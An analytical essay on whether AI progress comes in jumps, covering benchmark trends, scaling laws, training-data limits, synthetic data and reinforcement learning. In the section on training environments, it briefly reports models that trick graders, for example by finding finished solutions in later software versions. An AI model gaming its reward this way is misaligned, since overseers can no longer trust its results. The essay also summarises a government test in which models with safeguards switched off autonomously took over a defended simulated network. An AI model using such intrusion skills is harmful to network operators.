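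The leap happened at a different point in each run, and in some runs of the smaller models it never happened. All ten runs of the two largest sizes learned the task, and larger models generally learned it earlier. Baherwani and colleagues then took a model from just before its leap and gave 16 of its attention heads the patterns they would have just after it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the model had lacked little besides those patterns.

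They also trained models on an artificial puzzle with 16 separate rules. The loss stayed level for long stretches, then dropped sharply each time the model learned another rule. When the researchers built the right attention patterns into the model from the start, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

These models have at most 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the tasks are simple. Still, the experiments suggest how both sides can be right. A large model learns a vast number of small skills. If it learns each one suddenly but at different times, its overall ability rises smoothly. Overall ability would jump only if the model learned many skills at once, or if much of that ability depended on a single skill.

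### The change of slope in 2024

Broad measures of AI progress show no jump anywhere near as large as the historical ones, but they do show progress speeding up. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizons also began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI progress to find out what kind of change this was. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each one to the early data and checked how well it predicted the next six months. On three measures (the index, the time horizon and a combined mathematics score), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for models with reasoning and one for models without. The reasoning line started higher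 and rose two to three times as fast. These lines imply a one-off jump as well as a change of pace, but several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI couldn't rule them out.

The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a programming test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. This measure showed no speed-up, but it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

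The speed-up is well established, but its exact date is uncertain. If it happened by April 2024, reasoning models can't have caused it, because OpenAI released the first ones five months later. But Epoch AI's index scores from before 2023 are shaky, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that looking for a single breakpoint is a simplification, since the real change may be gradual.

The newest scores hint at a further speed-up. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, as Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. That is 12 points more than Claude Fable 5 had scored five months earlier. The previous 12-point gain, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, took ten months. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, by only five points, which is small for a jump. But five months of gains at twice the earlier pace is what the start of a lasting speed-up would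 look like.

An apparent jump in AI capabilities could be noise. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is as wide as about half a year's progress. Some evidence supports a real change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have recently been advancing about twice as fast as before. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments compared with human experts, found a break in the trend in December 2025 on one of its measures, but the apparent break on another could easily have been chance.

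### Time horizons and their error bars

METR's time horizons show a similar pattern, with larger numbers and more uncertainty. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time over the whole record barely changed, at 196 days, or 3.6-fold growth a year. For models since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, or sevenfold growth a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

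This growth has not included a very large jump, even when there was reason to expect one. Ryan Greenblatt had thought much heavier use of reinforcement learning and successful large training runs might bring the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

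*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that time horizons had been doubling every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. After two years at the faster pace, horizons are about ten times as long as they would have been at the old one. The essay predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's November figure does not show a slowdown yet.

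The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. A real jump of half a year's progress could easily go undetected, and an apparent one could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend for tasks that a model completes half the time, but Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found it on the trend or slightly below for tasks completed 80% of the time.

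Forecasts have been both too low and too high. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, after seeing Opus 4.6, she guessed over 100 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so judging by the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra, her first forecast was too low and her second too high. But METR has since changed its tasks, and stronger models have come out.

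Some of the uncertainty in METR's time horizons comes from the estimates of how long the tasks take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had completed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the difference between one person and another could more than double or more than halve the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

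Equal percentage increases in the time horizon also don't represent equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI systems and compared that with how long they take people. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so some of the growth that followed was relatively easy to achieve. Growth beyond 30 minutes was harder but hasn't slowed, which makes the recent speed-up look more real.

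The speed-up is much less certain for work that depends on judgement. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new tests for AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these tests useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, a rapid rise in measured horizons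 is weak evidence that AI's usefulness has grown as quickly.

### Tests that went from failure to success in months

Some individual results changed far more abruptly than the broad measures. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments where the player has to work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

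GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so changing only the software around the model raised its score by 30 points. Comparisons over time therefore need to use the same setup. On the standard setup, the rise over eight months was still very large.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded an even sharper change in hacking ability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over without human help in every run that finished, and both did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

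The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than intended. Earlier results had also given some warning, but only to people following the whole series of tests rather than just the hardest one. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network, eight months before reliable success on the hardest network.

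### How a smooth trend produces sudden successes

Abrupt results like these are compatible with steady progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the S-shaped curve that the index fits to each benchmark, scores change quickly only while models' capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. Imagine a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a steepness of one half per index point. The expected scores would be:

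| Model's score on the index | Expected score on the benchmark |
|---|---|
| 160 | 0.7% |
| 165 | 8% |
| 170 | 50% |
| 172 | 73% |
| 175 | 92% |

A 12-point rise on the index corresponds to a rise from below 1% to 73% on this benchmark. At 14 points a year, that takes about ten months of ordinary progress, which is similar to what happened on ARC-AGI-3. The numbers are invented, and ARC-AGI-3 scores may also have risen quickly because developers worked on the benchmark once it was public. But a benchmark score can rise this quickly without a jump in general capability.

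The index stays smooth because its benchmarks differ in difficulty. At any moment, models score near the maximum on some, score near zero on others, and are improving quickly on a few. Results on METR's individual tasks are similarly mixed. Cotra reports that of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

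For most practical purposes, performance on individual tasks matters more than the average. An employer wants to know whether a model can do a particular job, and the operator of a power grid wants to know whether it can break into that grid. A network attack is a chain of steps, like the problems in the first table. An attacker who completes only nine-tenths of the steps may gain very little, so the number of successful attacks can stay at zero while models get steadily better at every step.

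A network's operator can use the broad trend to estimate roughly how fast models are improving, but not how capable a model has to be to break into that particular network. Testers can get earlier warning by recording how far each attempt gets and repeating the test often enough to catch rare successes. How much earlier the warning comes depends on the pace of general progress. At 14 points a year, models take about four months to go from 8% to 50% on the imaginary benchmark, and at 28 points a year they take about two.

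## What more human-made training data would buy

Part of the steady rise on the index came from training each generation of models on more text than the last. People wrote nearly all of that text, and the supply is limited. A huge new supply might speed up AI progress, and a scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much.

### The scaling law

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

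L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. Many different words could follow "She moved to", for example. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. If β is 0.37, doubling the data cuts B/D^β by about 23%.

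The numbers published in 2022 were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed, and rounding made the errors worse. The old numbers implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for its own model. The new fit also gives about 20, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice. The corrected formula is:

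L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann's team tested its rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model the three terms are 1.8172, 0.0815 and 0.0752, which add up to a loss of 1.974. The table shows the effect of more data on a model of the same size. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 6ND in total.

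| Training data | Loss from limited data | Total loss | Total loss, 2022 numbers | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.075 | 1.974 | 1.921 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| 14 trillion tokens | 0.032 | 1.931 | 1.852 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.899 | 1.779 | Unlimited |

Unlimited data removes only the last term. The other two depend on how predictable language is and how big the model is. The 2024 correction roughly halves the estimated benefit of unlimited data, from 0.142 to 0.075.

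Small differences in loss can still matter a lot. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. By the corrected formula, this lowered the loss by only 0.02 to 0.03, yet Chinchilla scored over seven points higher on the MMLU exam questions.

Training the same model on ten times the data also takes ten times the compute, which a developer could use better by making the model and the dataset each about 3.2 times as large. That gives a loss of 1.921 instead of 1.931 and needs less than a third of the text. For any amount of compute, there is a dataset size that gives the lowest loss, and having more text available than that doesn't reduce the loss further. Many developers deliberately train smaller models on more text than this because smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version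 of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times what Chinchilla's rule suggests, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

Even training a 70-billion-parameter model on unlimited text, which is impossible, would only reduce the loss to 1.899. Growing the model and the dataset together would reach the same loss with about 39 times Chinchilla's compute, which is a little over two years of ordinary growth at fivefold a year. The estimate is rough because the original experiments used at most about 100 tokens per parameter, as *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) points out, and even the 14-trillion-token example uses 200.

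### How much text there is

More data would help most if developers were about to run out. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. An earlier version of the study predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The team moved that date later after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than books and scientific papers, and that models can train on the same text more than once.

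Villalobos and colleagues based their estimate of 300 trillion tokens on the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index, which hold about 510 trillion tokens. They judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of those tokens, or about 50 to 200 trillion, without much loss of quality. The estimate is higher than that range because it allows for using the same text several times.

Training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, while Villalobos and colleagues expected text on the web to grow by at most 10% a year. They therefore expected the largest training runs to use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. If developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run, this would happen a year or more earlier.

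The 2028 date still looks reasonable. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, The Decoder reports, which is about a ninth of the estimated stock. Villalobos and colleagues expect text to run out when training runs reach about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. That is 100 times the largest run Epoch AI lists, which is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. At fivefold growth a year, training runs would reach that size just under three years after Grok 4. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages that many developers start from, at over 100 trillion tokens, which fits Villalobos and colleagues' earlier estimate of 130 trillion.

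Some kinds of text are much scarcer. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists good code, mathematics, medical data and languages other than English. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the world's web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets for AI by 2028.

AI companies have also been buying printed books. A US judge ruled that training on legally purchased books is fair use, Fortune (2026) reports, and old books are free of AI-written text. The news site 404 Media hid a tracking device in an order of about 1,000 books, which ended up at an Amazon AI training facility, according to Willison (2026). But books don't add much text. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a dataset from Harvard Library's collections, has 242 billion tokens, less than 1% of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

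### Using the same text again

Developers can get more out of limited data by training on it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models to test how well this works. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

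Later passes help less and less. Early on, the model learns patterns that also occur in other text. As it runs out of these, it increasingly memorises the exact wording of the training data, which doesn't help it predict anything new. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that a dataset of U tokens, repeated R times after the first pass, is worth U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15)) tokens of fresh text. In multiples of the original dataset, that gives:

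| Passes | Worth in fresh text | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 8% |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 0% |

This formula doesn't allow for repetition making a model worse. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared small models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on fresh text. In about a quarter of the cases they could check, the model trained on repeated text did worse than one that had gone through the same text only once.

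They found that a second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. But the average value of the repeated text fell to half that of fresh text after four or five passes with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten with 300. The formula from 2023 puts that point at about 25 passes, so heavy repetition was much less useful in the newer measurements than the formula predicts. The best number of passes was also lower for larger models. When every model had the same billion tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with two billion.

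Chai and Xiong used the same training recipe throughout, but a different recipe can help. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With the usual recipe, too many passes or too many parameters eventually made the loss rise. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step and so makes memorising harder. Their largest models worked best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. At that setting, they did best after eight passes, even though they had 140 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's rule recommends for so little text.

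Kim and colleagues improved results further by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best result all their methods could reach together with unlimited compute. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but they also trained a single model that kept 83% of the benefit of averaging eight.

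In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used strong weight decay and also trained the model on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, so that it couldn't rely as much on memorised wording. Hiding tokens helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data.

If datasets kept growing at their old rate, a fivefold saving would delay a shortage by just under two years. Kim and colleagues expect the savings to persist at larger scales, but they are extrapolating from tests run mostly on 200 million tokens, and DeepSeek used over 150,000 times as many for V4-Pro. Developers would also have to pay for the extra compute, so these methods are more useful for keeping progress going than for speeding it up.

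### Private text, video and recordings of work

Far more text exists outside the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, but datasets grow so fast that adding all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. This text is also probably lower in quality, rival companies each hold only part of it, and using private messages would seriously violate people's privacy.

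The web holds about 1,350 trillion tokens of video and another 300 trillion of images, if each image or second of video counts as 30 tokens. Villalobos and colleagues conclude that this isn't enough to prevent a shortage either. Scientific instruments produce much more data, but nobody has shown that training on genome sequences or telescope readings makes a language model better at other things. Computer code is more encouraging. When Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python code into ordinary text, it had the same effect as doubling the data, even on tests that involved no programming.

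Paying people to write more would be very expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Recording people while they do their normal jobs would be cheaper. At 30 tokens a second, a 2,000-hour working year comes to 216 million tokens of video, so a million office workers could produce 216 trillion tokens a year. Much of that would be nearly identical pictures of a screen, and employers would have to protect confidential information and get workers' consent. But recordings would show the false starts, the corrections and the order in which people did things, while the web mostly contains finished reports and programs, with few records of how people made them. Recordings might therefore teach models skills that more web pages wouldn't.

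### ImageNet and the jump of 2012

The best historical case of a new kind of data leading to a jump is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced in 2009. From 2010, an annual contest gave researchers about 1.2 million of these photographs in 1,000 categories. Their programs then had to label new photographs, with five guesses for each. The best error rates were:

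| Year | Photographs with no correct guess |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 15.3% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |

The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. The runner-up, which used older methods, had an error rate of 26.2%. AlexNet was about three and a half years ahead of the trend if errors had kept falling by 2.4 percentage points a year, as they did from 2010 to 2011, or about five years ahead if they had kept falling by the same percentage each year. This trend is based on only two earlier contests, but AI Impacts also found that the jump was less than ten years' worth of progress. Errors then fell by almost 40% a year until 2015, compared with 9% a year before AlexNet.

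The dataset alone can't explain the timing, because contestants had already had it for two years. The basic design of the network was also decades old. But Krizhevsky could now train a large network on graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once and were originally made for video games. He used two ordinary gaming cards, and the training took five to six days.

The network still needed the data, because with 60 million parameters it could easily have memorised a small collection of photographs. Even with 1.2 million photographs, the team had to limit memorisation by adding shifted and mirrored copies and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. So the jump came from a large dataset, cheap computing power and a method that could use both, with the dataset available before the other two.

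### A jump, or a trend that doesn't slow down

Developers now have the chips and methods to train on general web text, but they may run short of it within a few years. Extra text of the same kind does little to speed up progress while they still have enough, and once they run short, it would mainly let them continue at the old pace.

A jump is possible if a shortage lasts for years and then ends suddenly. Suppose text runs out at 5 × 10²⁸ operations and developers keep increasing compute until they use 100 times as much, putting all the extra compute into larger models. By the corrected formula, their models would perform only as well as models trained with 24 times as much compute and enough text. If all the missing text then appeared at once, the next model would gain as much as from a fourfold increase in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that gain equals about ten months of compute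 growth, and less than that of overall progress, because methods improve too.

This calculation applies the formula to models far larger than those it was based on. The result could be too low, because the formula doesn't account for Xu and colleagues' finding that a shortage of data hurts large models more than small ones. But better ways of reusing text would reduce the benefit of new text. New supplies also tend to arrive gradually, as companies sign contracts, scan books and collect recordings. A jump of several years' progress from ordinary text is therefore unlikely.

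A new kind of data could have a larger effect on particular skills, as ImageNet did on object recognition. Recordings of people working are the most plausible candidate among human-made data. If they taught models a job that the web barely documents, performance at that job could jump while the general index rose only a little. Developers also wouldn't have to wait three years for the hardware and methods to use the recordings, as they did with ImageNet.

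## Training data that AI systems produce themselves

AI models can produce new training data themselves, so developers don't have to rely on people for it. A model can rewrite existing text, or it can practise on tasks and learn from its own attempts. Rewriting mostly helps a model learn more from what people have already written, while practice can teach it things nobody wrote down. Practice is the most likely cause of the faster progress since 2024.

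### Rewriting existing text

A rewriter is a language model that turns a web page into another format, such as a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. The new version adds few facts, if any, but a model can learn more from seeing the same facts in several forms than from reading the same page repeatedly. Training AlexNet on shifted and mirrored copies of photographs helped for a similar reason.

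Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, fitted a scaling law to mixtures of original and rewritten text:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The first two terms are the usual ones for model size and amount of data. R is the share of the training tokens that are rewrites. The lowest possible loss, E, now depends on R, because rewriting changes how closely the training text resembles the test text. F is a penalty for repeating original text, and it is zero as long as the T tokens of original text are enough for a single pass.

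Roberts and colleagues also counted the compute spent on rewriting. Reading a page and writing a new version takes about four operations per token for each of the rewriter's parameters, while training takes six per token for each parameter of the new model. Their rewriter had 1.7 billion parameters, so rewriting a third of the text would take almost four times as much compute as training a model with 100 million parameters, but less than 2% as much as training one with 22 billion. That helps explain why the best share of rewritten text rose with the compute budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²².

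To check the forecast, the researchers trained four models with 22 billion parameters, using 10²² operations each, on data that was 0%, 32%, 50% or 100% rewritten text. The model with 32% did best on general text. Its loss was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for the model trained only on original pages. It also beat the model that rewrote the text on 10 of 16 text sources, with about a tenth of that model's training compute.

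Rewriting only partly explains that last result. The new model had 13 times as many parameters as the rewriter, and the model trained without any rewrites also beat the rewriter on six of those ten sources, though the rewriter stayed slightly ahead on average, at 0.972, because it was much better at predicting computer code. Rewrites also helped greatly with code and mathematics, but the rewriter had learned these from better data than the web pages in this experiment, so some of the benefit came from knowledge it passed on.

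A company building the world's best model can't train it on text from a better one. Roberts and colleagues imitated this situation by having a model rewrite 5 billion tokens of web text. The rewriter was the same size as the new model and had trained on the same text. The only outside help was 7 million tokens of sample rewrites from a stronger model. At every size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, adding rewrites to the training data gave a lower loss on general text than the best training run on original text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew from the equivalent of three passes over the original text to 24.

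A rewriter can also focus on what the model hasn't learned yet. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) rewarded their rewriter for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source and producing text useful to the current model. They updated it whenever the main model stopped improving. With a tenth of the usual amount of text, this method replaced 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as plain repetition did. If datasets kept growing at their old rate, that would delay a text shortage by about a year and a half to two years. But Yu and Xiong's models had at most 2 billion parameters, and Roberts and colleagues found that rewriting helped less when the original text was better.

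### Model collapse

If each generation of AI models learns from text written by the previous generation, mistakes can build up, an effect called model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues explain in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that rare things disappear first. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain disease, and each model learns from a million documents written by the one before. There is a 37% chance that none of the new documents mentions the disease, and then no later model can learn about it.

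Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of a language model with 125 million parameters, each on text that the previous one had generated. When the researchers kept none of the original text, later generations became worse at predicting real articles. When they kept a random 10% of it, the decline was minor.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that model collapse comes from throwing the old data away. They trained series of small models on children's stories and had each model write a new collection as large as the first. The loss rose from one generation to the next when they replaced the old stories with the new ones, but stayed level or fell when they kept both.

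They also proved a similar result for a much simpler kind of model. If new data replace old data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the error after ten generations is ten times the error after one. If the data accumulate, the tenth generation's output is only a tenth of the total and adds only a hundredth as much error as the first. The total error then never exceeds 1.65 times the first generation's error, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. In a test with pictures of faces, though, models trained on accumulated data still seemed to lose details such as glasses.

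Later theoretical papers disagree. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that the damage generally persists unless the share of synthetic data shrinks towards zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that keeping the old data protects well-behaved models but that some others still collapse. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers use the word for any increase in error and others only for error that grows without limit, so they can look at the same graph and disagree about whether the model has collapsed.

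*Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture of real and synthetic data with the same total amount of real data. The comparison shows that a synthetic document can be worth less than a real one, but a developer who has run out of text would add synthetic documents to all the real ones available. So collapse is unlikely to stop progress as long as developers keep their original data. The loss of rare knowledge is a more realistic concern, and Schaeffer and colleagues agree.

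### Learning from practice

With reinforcement learning, a model can go beyond the text it was first trained on. Each training task consists of an instruction, such as to fix a bug so that a set of tests passes, and a grader, usually a program that checks whether the model succeeded. The model attempts each task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

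Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem and gets four right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25, so in the simplest version each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. The sign of each number determines whether the update makes the tokens in that attempt more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from them.

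The model also needs a training environment, which consists of the actions it can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and everything those actions affect, such as a set of files or a copy of a shopping website. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI in January 2026. They reported that one copy of a website could support hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often contained just one.

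A task typically cost $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack cost about $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. If spent entirely on tasks, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. The compute used to train on each task might cost another $2,400, so a cheap but badly made task can waste more money than it saves.

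Good training tasks are harder to get than funding. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about models that trick the grader, for example by finding the finished solution in a later version of the same software. Many of the website copies made for training were too buggy to be useful, and large numbers of task writers were difficult to manage. Developers want a model to succeed at a task at least 2% or 3% of the time at first, and may drop the task once the success rate reaches about 70%, so they need a continual supply of harder tasks as models improve.

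Models also learn slowly from practice. In ordinary training, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a long task may take over a million tokens of work before the model gets a single pass or fail grade, which carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds only 3% of the time, each grade carries about 0.2 bits on average, because most results are predictable failures.

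### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In board games, AI systems can produce training data by playing against themselves, so generating more data requires only more computing power. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, starting with random moves and using no human games. Before each move, it used its neural network to guide a search through possible continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the move the search had chosen and the winner of the game, and the improved network made later searches better too.

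After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master, a much stronger program, by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind then used a more general program, AlphaZero, to learn three games from their rules:

| Game | Time to overtake an established program | Total training time | Match result |
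|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 9 hours | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 2 hours (Elmo) | 12 hours | Won 91% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 30 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 13 days | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

The training times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. One chip would have needed over two years to generate as many games as they did in four hours. The best standard of play also rose less suddenly than the training times suggest. On DeepMind's rating scale, AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, was 1,119 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero was only 327 points above Master, so doing without human data didn't cause a huge jump in the quality of play.

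Several things made this possible. The rules of board games let a computer simulate play exactly and determine the winner immediately, at no cost. The opponent was always about as strong as the learner, so the games never became too easy or too hard. The search gave the network something to learn from every move, not just the final result.

Language models have few of the advantages of systems that play board games. They can produce unlimited attempts, but people still design many of the tasks, and a program can reliably mark only some kinds of work. A model negotiating a contract, for example, can't find out how the other side would have responded to a different offer. Developers started with mathematics and programming, which are the most similar to board games.

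### How much practice explains the speed-up of 2024

The clearest evidence that practice raised AI capabilities comes from comparing models that share a starting point. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on its earlier model V3. V3 scores 133 on Epoch AI's index, and R1, released less than four weeks later, scores 140. Models without reasoning were gaining only 6 points a year, so they would have taken over a year to improve that much. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, the reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ operations. That is about 20% of what V3's initial training took, and would have cost about $1 million. R1 wrote roughly 2 trillion tokens during this training, more than Chinchilla's entire training text.

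OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains over GPT-4o to reasoning training, not to much more training compute. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, says that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and GPT-5. If so, 21 points of progress came from what OpenAI did after the initial training. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning, scored 138 in February 2025, after o1 had scored 143.

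The timing fits less well, since Epoch AI dates the speed-up on its index to April 2024, before the first reasoning models. In *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum discussion of the similar speed-up in time horizons, one recalculation also gave April 2024 as the most likely date. But it gave a 5% chance that the change came before 2023, so the dates are too uncertain to rule out reasoning models as the cause.

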